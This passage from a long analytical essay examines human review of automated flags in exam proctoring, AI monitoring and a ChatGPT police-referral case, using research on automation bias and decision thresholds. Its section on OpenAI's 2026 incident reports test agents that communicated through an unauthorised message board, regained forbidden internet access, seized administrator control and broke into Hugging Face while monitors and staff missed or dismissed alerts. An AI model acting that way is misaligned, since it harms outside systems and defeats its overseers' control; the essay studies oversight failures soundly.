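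Reviewers of exam recordings take minutes over a case and not three seconds, so slips of this kind should be uncommon. Fleck and Mitroff made the same point about radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a large study from 2003 in which prevalence had no significant effect on them. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later did find an effect in radiologists. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that experts missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work and only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. (They may also have been more attentive in the second setting because they knew it was a test.)

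*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete summary. It covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications and tests whether people miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from other items or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell targets from other items barely changed, but the evidence they demanded rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be smaller, since small studies tended to report bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

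Demanding more evidence when violations are rare is reasonable and fits the rule for thresholds from Swets and colleagues. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a tumour or serious sabotage by an AI agent.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because repeatedly hearing that nothing was there taught them how rare the targets were. Exam reviewers almost never get such feedback, so laboratory results probably overstate their problem. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start counting milder examples as real ones become rare. A reviewer who hasn't seen clear cheating for weeks might start to find a glance at the ceiling suspicious. This doesn't reliably happen in visual search, and reviewing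 a recording involves both searching and categorising, so it is hard to say which result applies.

The prevalence that reviewers experience is the precision of the flags they receive, not the base rate. In the 1,000-session exam it is 30%, so the effect of low prevalence should be modest. In the AI monitoring example it is below 0.1%, a level at which reviewers can perform very poorly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A second automated filter that raised precision to about 7%, as in the earlier calculation, would save reviewers time and probably make them better at recognising the real cases.

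### Looking only where the software points

The Twente researchers expected people to be better than the software at recognising some kinds of cheating, but worse at paying attention during a tedious task. The reviewers did report that watching an entire recording was very boring and that concentrating for long was very hard, and all of them switched to clicking on the highlights in Proctorio's report.

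This doesn't fit well with the review plan, under which reviewers were to watch 20 of the 40 recorded attempts in full, look at the marked peaks in 12 and spot-check 8. Bergmans and colleagues state that reviewers watched the high-scoring recordings in full, but if everyone switched to the highlights, they presumably watched only parts of some of them. The reviewers were six staff members taking part in research on review quality, with about five students each. A lecturer with 150 students and no researcher asking for notes is unlikely to be more thorough.

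Boredom may be a direct cause of misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that were either rare (10% of trials) or common (50%). It attributes the misses of rare targets mainly to wandering attention. Clicking on highlights is therefore a sensible reaction to a task that few people can do well for an hour, but the reviewer's search then covers little that the software's search did not.

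Eye tracking suggests that this happens even with a single still image, where looking at the rest takes only seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI sometimes failed to mark a cancer. In those cases, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at fewer places and for less time. They evidently took the absence of a mark to mean that there was nothing to see. Marks also slowed readers, who needed 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none.

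Even a thoroughly sceptical proctoring reviewer can fail this way, though the failure is easy to confuse with deference. Someone who correctly dismisses twelve flagged glances may still clear a student who had a phone on the desk during an unflagged minute. Training in how to assess flags wouldn't help, because the reviewer assessed them well. The Anthropic researcher who reads summaries of AI transcripts could make the same kind of mistake.

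### When a second check adds little

The usual argument for human review is that two imperfect checks are much better than one. How much better depends on how often they fail together:

chance that both err = chance that the monitor errs × chance that the reviewer errs when the monitor has erred

The reviewer's ordinary error rate is correct for the last number only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, meaning that the reviewer does no worse on the cases the monitor got wrong than on other cases.

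In the exam with 1,000 sessions, the monitor wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest students. Suppose a reviewer wrongly finds cheating in 5% of unmarked recordings of honest students. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, the reviewer will uphold about 5 of the 95 false flags, removing about 95% of the errors. If the reviewer instead goes along with half of the false flags, about 48 honest students will be found to have cheated, so review will remove only half of the errors.

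The mammography experiment shows how large the shortfall can be. In the last 40 mammograms, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced readers made errors on about 20% of images even when the suggestion was correct. If the errors had been independent, the suggestion and the reader would both have been wrong on about 6% of the images, but both were wrong on about 24%. For the very experienced readers, the expected figure was 5% and the actual figure was 16%.

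Bergmans and colleagues concede that their reviewers' findings were not completely independent of Proctorio, whose flags had guided them. Hiding the flags from reviewers, as ExamSoft's chief executive said his company does, would remove this influence, but someone would then have to watch the whole recording, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

Errors can also coincide when neither check influences the other, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. When a display contained one clearly visible target and one that was hard to see, people missed something both times in 17.8% of displays. Based on figures in the abstract, independent errors would have produced about 10.8%. If people missed something equally often on both viewings, a second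 look caught a little under half of the displays they had got wrong the first time, instead of the two thirds expected from independent errors. When both targets were easy to see, the repeated misses were consistent with chance. *Errors in visual search* reaches the same conclusion, that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but tend to miss the same hard ones again.

A second reviewer helps most when cheating is plainly visible and the first reviewer missed it through inattention. A second reviewer helps less when a blurred room scan or badly placed camera makes the recording ambiguous, and not at all when the recording doesn't contain the evidence. EFF also worries that human review by the vendor may lead schools to trust the vendor more and check less themselves.

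Reviewing only flagged sessions protects only against false accusations, whether or not the reviewer judges independently. The reviewer can't catch cheaters the monitor missed, and will also clear some it flagged correctly. If the monitor flags 80% of cheaters and an independent reviewer recognises 80% of those, the pipeline catches 64%. If the reviewer instead watched every session and the school acted when either check found something, it would catch 96%, but there would be more false accusations and the reviewer would have to do all the viewing that the flags were meant to save. People who say that a human reviewer adds a layer of security often seem to imagine someone checking every session, even when the reviewer they describe sees only the flagged ones.

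### What helps reviewers

Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to work very well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals. Researchers have had similar trouble with the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list a series of failed remedies. Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at made no difference. Making them wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Filming them while they searched improved detection overall but did nothing about the extra misses of rare targets. (Proctoring the proctors, in other words, helps a little.)

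The low-prevalence effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. But people given this instruction always pick something, so their choice doesn't show whether a target is present. When other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

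Becker and colleagues had more success with planted cases. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one block of trials, they added 50 displays with feedback on the answer. Some students got these in a single batch, half with targets, and others got them scattered among the ordinary displays, all with targets. Both versions improved detection of the real targets about equally, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier experiment with batches had also reduced misses but, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, increased false alarms.

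However, when students had to look for two different letters, planted cases mainly helped them find the letter that appeared most often in those cases. Planting recordings of students with phones might make reviewers better at spotting phones but not at noticing a voice from the next room. The planted cases have to resemble the violations that the school is missing, and the school usually doesn't know what those are.

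The evidence on using two reviewers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which one didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than double screening.

Moving alert review from instructors to departmental staff may be both the simplest and the largest improvement on record in exam proctoring. At Iowa, departmental staff reviewed more than 90% of alerts, compared with 14% where instructors kept the task. These figures don't show how well staff judged what they saw, but planted cases and other remedies can't help a reviewer who never opens the recording.

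### Human oversight in law

European law relies heavily on the reviewer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The organisation that uses the system, such as a university, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

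The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original schedule they would have applied for only a few months, too short a time to show whether they improve review.

If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent automation bias, making reviewers aware of it is a weak remedy. The Act goes further for AI that identifies people remotely by their face or other biometric data. At least two competent people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, which is meant to give the second check the independence it needs. The Act has no such rule for exam monitoring.

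The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A lecturer who fails a student because of a red score, without opening the recording, might well infringe that right. Having a person sign off on the decision may not be enough to comply. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a suspicion score might count as an automated decision if reviewers nearly always follow it, though a court would have to consider how exam boards use the scores.

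In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people behave in that role. He concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, since they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He argues that the policies can do harm by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed tools, because a human is supposedly there to catch the errors, and by shifting the blame for those errors from the institution and the vendor to the human overseer. EFF makes a very similar complaint about proctoring companies.

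Defenders of oversight can point to the California bar exam, where reviewers dismissed more than 98% of the flags. Without them, over 3,000 more people would have been in trouble. These reviewers didn't defer to the software, although they may have cleared some cheaters. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks, keep records and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, so it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. And if a flawed tool will be used anyway, a student is better off with a reviewer who catches half of its false flags than with no reviewer.

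That last argument assumes that the school would use the tool either way, which Green disputes. A university that had to choose between fully automated punishment and no proctoring software might well choose no software. The promise of human review makes using the software look acceptable, but the review may then not take place.

Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before they adopt it. He doesn't propose removing people from the process. The Iowa audit shows that some of this evidence is easy to collect. For courses whose instructors reviewed alerts themselves, the university could have learned from its own logs that 86% of the alerts went unread. To find out whether the department's reviewers judged the other courses' alerts correctly, it would have needed recordings with known answers.

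## From a reviewed flag to a decision

A reviewer can watch a flagged recording carefully and still not know whether the student cheated. The burden of proof then determines what the school does. The school can either clear the student unless someone shows that the student cheated, or act against the student unless someone shows that the flag was wrong.

In the exam with 1,000 sessions, the monitor flagged 95 honest students and 40 of the 50 cheaters. Suppose a careful reviewer can see that 10 of the flagged cheaters cheated and that 65 of the flagged honest students did not. The other 60 recordings are unclear, and 30 of them show cheaters.

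| Default for the 60 unclear cases | Cheaters punished | Honest students punished | End-to-end detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the student | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| Act on the flag | 40 | 30 | 80% |

The software and the reviewer are equally good in both rows. A school could quadruple its detection rate by changing the default, but it would also uphold cases against 30 honest students. So a low number of upheld cases doesn't show that the monitor or the reviewers did badly, since the school may have required strong evidence.

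### When to act on an unclear case

The better default depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the probability that the violation is real, C the cost of acting wrongly, and H the cost of wrongly letting the case go. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it does harm only if the person is innocent. Letting go has an expected cost of p × H. Acting is therefore cheaper when

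p > C / (C + H)

H should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a school can't do anything useful about a violation, letting it go adds nothing to H.

Suppose that failing an honest student does ten times as much harm as letting a cheater keep a grade, so C is 10 and H is 1. The school should then act only if the probability of cheating is above 10/11, or about 91%. (The English jurist William Blackstone used the same ratio in the 18th century in writing that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.) The probability is 50% for the 60 unclear recordings, so the school should clear them all. Clearing them does 30 units of harm, one for each cheater who gets away, while punishing them all would do 300.

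But the school could also ask each of the 60 students to explain their answers in a short oral exam. If the time and worry amount to only half a unit of harm for an honest student, the threshold for asking falls to 0.5/1.5, or 33%, and the unclear cases are above it. If the oral exam reliably separates the two groups, the total harm is 15 units, half the harm of clearing everyone. The burden of proof therefore depends on the action, and evidence too weak to justify a failing grade can still justify a follow-up question.

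With AI agents, ignoring a correct alert can do more harm than acting on a false one, the reverse of the exam case. Suppose an alert indicates that an agent under test has tried to enter a computer system without permission, and the staff on duty think there is a 5% chance that the alert is right. Pausing the test needlessly loses 1 unit of computing time, and letting a real break-in continue does harm equal to 200 units. Staff should pause the test if the chance of a break-in is above 1/201, or about 0.5%, so they should pause it here. The expected loss is 10 units if the test continues and 0.95 if they pause it. Staff who applied the 91% standard from the exam would let the test continue even if a break-in were more likely than not.

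I made up these costs for illustration, and real ones are hard to agree on, partly because different people bear them.

The honest student bears most of C, while much of H falls on classmates and future employers. A university that considered only the effects on itself might punish too readily, or too rarely if misconduct cases take up a lot of staff time. Applying the rule also requires a value for p, which a suspicion score doesn't provide. Institutions therefore mostly express their standards in words.

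### California's notices

The State Bar of California first decided whether to send a notice to each bar examinee it suspected. According to ABA Journal, examinees had 10 days to respond in writing. Staff then decided whether to uphold the notice, which required clear and convincing evidence of a violation. In American law, this standard lies between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". Courts don't attach a number to it, but if it means a probability of about 75%, it suits cases where a wrongful finding is three times as bad as a wrongful dismissal.

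An upheld notice could lead to a warning, a score of zero for the flagged sessions or the whole exam, or a negative mark in the evaluation of the applicant's character and fitness to be a lawyer. Under the cost rule, a zero for the whole exam should require much stronger evidence than a warning, because it would hurt an innocent person much more.

The notices themselves needed less evidence, since all they did was ask for an explanation. The State Bar dismissed eight for every one it upheld. At those odds, sending them was worthwhile if a needless notice did less than an eighth of the harm of leaving a violation uninvestigated. (This uses the average notice. The weakest ones would have had worse odds.)

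These notices seem to have done more harm than a polite request for an explanation, which might well pass that test. Megan Zavieh, a lawyer who represented 19 of the recipients, described them as "absolutely panicked". Some notices were unsigned and undated, so it was unclear when the 10 days ended. Examinees who contested an upheld notice wouldn't get their scores until the hearings and appeals were over, and they couldn't take the February 2021 exam in the meantime. An honest examinee who received only a warning might therefore have been better off accepting it. Several law school deans urged the State Bar to let people take the February exam while they challenged their notices.

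The defence lawyer Erin Joyce says nobody reviewed the recordings before the notices went out. If she is right, the examinees had to respond to flags that no person had yet judged worth pursuing. The State Bar says its staff did review the recordings first. The 3,190 flags led to only 432 notices, which fits the State Bar's account better, although an automatic filter by type of flag could also have reduced the number.

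Joyce and the State Bar also disagreed about appeals. A State Bar document described a route from an administrative hearing to the Committee of Bar Examiners and finally to the California Supreme Court, but Joyce later told ABA Journal that the agency was claiming there was no appeal process for upheld notices.

A high standard of evidence also protects people less if the rule is broad. The notices cited examinees whose eyes were intermittently out of view, whose audio had not worked, or who had left their computers. A recording can easily provide clear and convincing evidence that an examinee's eyes were out of view, but having them out of view is very weak evidence of cheating.

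Missing audio is particularly hard to judge because the recording can't show that the examinee was silent. In Tennessee, which withheld six scores, law professor Paula Schaefer said the state board had contacted two recent graduates about problems with their audio or video. Both denied cheating and said their practice tests had raised no flags. The board held back their scores while it decided, so it acted on unclear cases before resolving them.

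### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security weaknesses, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI's August technical report records in unusual detail what staff noticed and decided before the break-in.

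| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
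| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and fixed weaknesses, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation that day and had fully blocked it by 20 July |

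The alert on 27 June was correct, and the people who investigated it found the message board that the agents were using to communicate. The flag and the review had both worked two weeks before the break-in, and the evaluation continued because of what staff decided next.

It isn't clear why they decided this. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, criticizes the technical report for containing no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. One plausible explanation is that suspicious network activity is much less alarming when it comes from a hacking test. A port scan that could indicate a break-in on an office computer may just be part of the task for an agent taking ExploitGym. But that explanation became weaker once responders knew that supposedly separate agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them.

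On 5 July, staff removed the agents' credentials, blocked known weaknesses and told the supplier of the affected software. However, OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood". The responders seem to have treated the incident mainly as a software fault, so they repaired the software. The agents were still willing to look for ways around their restrictions, and they regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed.

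This makes it doubtful that a brief stop on 27 June would have prevented the break-in. It would have helped only if someone had used the time to find out what the agents were doing and had kept the evaluation off until it was safe to restart. A pause needs rules for both stopping and restarting. OpenAI now plans to specify who can approve a restart.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. According to the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post uses "should". For 27 June, "should" seems fairer even without hindsight, because staff already knew that the agents were doing things they were not supposed to be able to do, and stopping one evaluation for a few days would have caused little disruption.

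Better decisions alone would not have been enough, though. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the break-in, and judges the company's monitoring inadequate. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, so its monitoring missed the break-in. The company says the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, and staff had far more than a day to act after the 27 June alert.

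### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI has since changed the default for its most serious alerts. Its monitors now read the reasoning and actions of models in training and testing, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

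This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue. On 27 June, staff could acknowledge that the alert was real and still decide it wasn't serious enough to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, a severe alert always leads to a pause if it turns out to be real or if nobody can explain it in time.

The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. According to the technical report, the agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, about two hours after a 30-minute limit would have run out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. But OpenAI only later connected the alert with ExploitGym, so the responders might not have known what to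 pause at 12:33. The company is building tools to find and halt evaluations quickly, which would help.

The decision can also go wrong earlier, when the monitor or a member of staff rates an alert's severity. If either had rated the 27 June alert as moderate, the 30-minute rule would not have applied. OpenAI says it is developing a framework that defines which behaviours require escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents. If the definitions were vague, staff would regain much of the discretion that the rule removes.

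How much time the rule takes up in pauses depends on how many severe alerts are false and how quickly staff can recognise them. Suppose there are 100 severe alerts a month, one of them real, and each pause lasts four hours. If staff can't rule out any of the false alerts in time, there will be 100 pauses, totalling 400 hours. If all the alerts came from one training run, that run would be paused for more than half the month. If staff can rule out 90 of the 99 false alerts within 30 minutes, there will be only 10 pauses, totalling 40 hours.

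If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and letting a real break-in continue does 200, as assumed earlier, the rule is worthwhile in both cases, because even 99 needless pauses do less harm than one break-in. If only one severe alert in 1,000 were real, the rule would be worthwhile only if staff could quickly rule out at least four-fifths of the false alerts.

People may tolerate fewer interruptions than the calculation allows. A researcher whose training run has stopped for the tenth time this month will want the next alert to be false, and the staff on call will know it. The staff may begin to accept weak explanations, or ask for the monitor to rate fewer alerts as severe. OpenAI's technical report requires them to determine "conclusively" that an alert is a false positive, which should help, but 30 minutes is a short time to reach a conclusive judgment about a long transcript. Checking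 afterwards whether dismissed alerts really were false would show whether standards were slipping.

A pause can also last much longer than four hours. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new procedure and the much broader pause that followed the incident. OpenAI says its response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". If staff expect every pause to become that disruptive, they will be slower to start one.

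OpenAI is also working on shutting down evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page, and it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. That would remove the half-hour delay, but also the chance for a person to prevent a needless stop during that time.

### Whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user

OpenAI also monitors ChatGPT users. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account of a user in British Columbia, Canada. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, but OpenAI did ban the account.

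On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge and then killed herself. Her victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

As in California, OpenAI applied different standards to two decisions about the same case. Breaking the usage policy was enough for a ban, but a referral to the police required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had not identified credible or imminent planning (*ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, 2026). The software had flagged the right account and reviewers had taken it seriously, but the case was unclear, and the default in unclear cases was not to call the police.

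The cost rule seems to favour calling the police. Suppose a mass shooting is 100,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a referral would prevent one shooting in four. Then H is 25,000 times C, and OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 25,000 chance of carrying out an attack. The one-in-four figure is a guess and could be too high here, because the police had already visited this user's home several times over mental health concerns and had at one point temporarily removed guns from it.

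However, C changes as referrals increase. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and many write about violence because they are working on a novel, following the news or describing their own fears. If the company referred 50,000 of them a year, the police could not investigate each one properly, and the few dangerous people might get less attention than they do now. Users might also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it could have directed to help. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

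These are good reasons not to refer every flagged account, but weaker reasons not to refer this one. Few flagged accounts can have led a dozen employees to debate calling the police, so referring such cases would probably not have overwhelmed anyone. Outsiders can't easily judge how alarming the messages were. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce information about the user's interactions with its products, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to the Canadian Press report *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Several victims and families are suing OpenAI.

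Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible. They now allow for the possibility that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to the police if the company discovered it today.

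The basic standard is much the same as before. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still describes notifying the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the evidence that can meet this standard has changed, and mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. This seems sensible, since few people planning an attack will write down when they intend to do it. However, a company that rewrote its criteria would be expected to find that they covered its best-known failure. A better test is how many other accounts would be referred to the police under the new criteria, and O'Leary gives no figure.

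OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after the police had made her name public. A ban is an easy response to an unclear case, but if the person opens another account, it may do little more than end the conversation the company could see.

It is also unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that the work with outside experts had begun several months earlier, but Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date and got no answer. If the change came before February, OpenAI could have gone back over accounts it had banned under the old criteria and might have referred this one before the shooting. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked the company in March to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year.

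## Deterrence without detection

Proctoring software could be worthwhile even if it never caught anyone, provided that students don't cheat because they expect it to catch them. A university that counts only upheld cases will overlook this benefit. Deterrence is probably the best argument for proctoring software, and it could hold even though Proctorio flagged none of the cheaters at Twente.

The argument has three premises: students believe they might get caught, this belief stops some of them from cheating, and they keep believing it after using the software. The belief alone could be enough to deter them. Suppose that getting caught is 20 times as bad for a student as getting away with cheating is good. A student who weighs only these two outcomes will cheat if the chance of getting caught seems lower than 1 in 21, or about 5%. Only the perceived chance matters, so software that catches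 nobody deters as well as software that catches half of all cheaters, as long as students can't tell the two apart.

There is decent evidence that students hold this belief. Bergmans and colleagues report that a clear majority of the 30 students at Twente thought Proctorio would prevent cheating. *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams* (Hylton, Levy and Dringus, 2016) found that students without a webcam proctor saw more opportunity to cheat than students with one. Many test takers in the 2024 survey by Hutchinson and colleagues thought they could still cheat, but a student who expects cheating to succeed can still find a 10% risk of getting caught too high.

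### Does the threat change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment without cameras, in which Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2015) tested warnings about cheating. Heard's *Mitigating Academic Dishonesty in Online Testing* summarises the experiment. Before the exam, some students had to retype an honour code, and others a statement that they understood the consequences of cheating. The researchers then counted how many students in each group had copied text or used the decoy website, which helped produce the estimate of about 30% cheating in an open online course.

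| Share who cheated | No message | Honour code | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 34.4% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| February 2015 | 26.2% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The warning cut measured cheating by about half both times, although the second result was only weakly significant. The honour code had no significant effect, so the threat of consequences seems to have mattered more than the reminder to be honest. However, some warned students may have switched to kinds of cheating the researchers couldn't measure.

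In *Distance Exams*, Humbert and Lambin describe a randomised trial in which they warned half of the students they had identified as cheaters in earlier exams. Their preliminary results show that the warning was effective. But these students had good reason to believe the warning, since they had already been caught.

### Scores with and without proctoring

Most researchers can't observe cheating directly, so they compare scores instead. If proctoring prevents cheating, scores should be lower on proctored exams.

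*Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) compared test results with and without webcam proctoring for 147 students in nine sections of an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. Four instructors used webcam proctoring for some or all of their tests. Students averaged 74% on tests with a camera and 89% on tests without one, and the gap grew to 17 points after adjusting for the difficulty and length of the tests. Students used 20% of the allotted time with a camera and 41% without one.

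Scores didn't drop in the one section that locked the browser without filming. Students there averaged 93%, which suggests that the camera caused the lower scores elsewhere, but one section is too few to separate the effect of the lock from that of the instructor.

Cheating would have to be common to explain the whole 17-point gap. A student who would honestly have scored 74% can gain at most 26 points, so about two-thirds of such students would have had to cheat, even if every cheater got full marks. If the cheaters were weaker students who would have scored 50%, one third would be enough. Those rates are possible on a vocabulary test taken at home, but they are high enough that other explanations are worth considering. Instructors, rather than random assignment, determined which sections had cameras. Students also dropped out at different rates, with 15 of 80 leaving the proctored sections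 and 7 of 100 leaving the others.

Dendir and Maxwell (2020) found gaps of a similar size when they compared 648 students who took two online courses before or after the courses adopted Respondus Monitor. According to Topaz and Bahl, average scores were 18.6 points lower with proctoring in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. Little else about the courses changed, but the students were different people, and the researchers acknowledge that the stress of being on camera may explain some of the gap.

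Vazquez and Chiang (2021), in *Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?*, compared two kinds of proctoring. One class met in person and had live proctors, while the other was online and used ProctorU. The exams were open-book, so the main thing a proctor could prevent was students working together. Bergmans and colleagues list how much higher the unproctored students scored on each exam:

| | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Exam 3 |
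|---|---|---|---|
| Live proctor in a classroom | 11.1% | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Web-based proctor | 5% | 0.8% | – |

Sitting in a supervised room makes it physically harder to work with a friend, so the much larger effect in the classroom doesn't necessarily mean that students feared live proctors more. A score gap from a classroom reflects both deterrence and lost opportunity to cheat, which makes it weak evidence of how a webcam affects students at home.

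Two studies that compared the same students' scores with and without a proctor found smaller gaps than those in the Ohio course. *Learning to cheat* (Chen, Azad and colleagues, 2020) followed 510 students in a programming course through five proctored and four unproctored exams. The students scored 3.3 points higher without proctoring. In *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?* (Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez, 2024), 567 economics students each took one of three midterms, chosen at random, in a classroom with a human proctor. They scored 7.8 points lower on the proctored exam.

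Hylton and colleagues found no significant difference. This could mean that few students cheated in either group, or that the webcam failed to deter those who did. Cheating that continues under proctoring raises both groups' averages, so it doesn't show up in the gap between them. The same problem affects *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, a study of a Dutch economics programme that found no convincing evidence of more cheating under online proctoring than under face-to-face proctoring. Webcams may have deterred cheating as well as invigilators did, or students may have cheated more online without the grades revealing it.

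### Anxiety as a rival explanation

Hylton and colleagues found that unproctored students scored about 3% higher than proctored students and spent about 30% longer on the exam. They suggest that the proctored students did slightly worse because they were anxious. The difference in time doesn't show whether anxiety or cheating explains the scores, because the unproctored students may have spent longer looking up answers, but anxious proctored students may also have rushed.

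Proctoring seems to make many students anxious. In *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, Woldeab and Brothen (2021) surveyed 237 students who had taken exams with Proctorio, and most agreed that proctored exams were more stressful. Worry about false flags did not directly lower their scores. But in an earlier study of 631 students, Woldeab and Brothen (2019) found that those with high test anxiety scored lower, especially when an online service proctored the exam.

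The randomised experiment by Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much anxiety matters. Proctoring lowered scores by about 4 points among students with low test anxiety, 7 among those with moderate anxiety, and 11 among those with high anxiety. If 4 points of each group's drop are unrelated to anxiety, anxiety accounts for about half of the overall drop. But fewer than one student in ten had low anxiety, so the 4-point figure is uncertain. Anxious students may also have collaborated more when nobody was watching, in which case some of their larger drop reflects cheating.

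Anxiety alone is unlikely to explain all the gaps between proctored and unproctored scores. Topaz and Bahl cite a combined analysis of 49 studies with more than 100,000 test takers, in which unproctored scores were 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. The advantage was concentrated in tasks whose answers are easy to look up online. Cheating helps most on such tasks, but anxiety should lower proctored scores on other tasks too.

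So proctoring probably prevents some cheating, but it is very uncertain how much webcam software prevents. The gaps for it range from almost nothing to more than 18 points, and the largest come from comparisons without random assignment.

### What the Brown scores can prove

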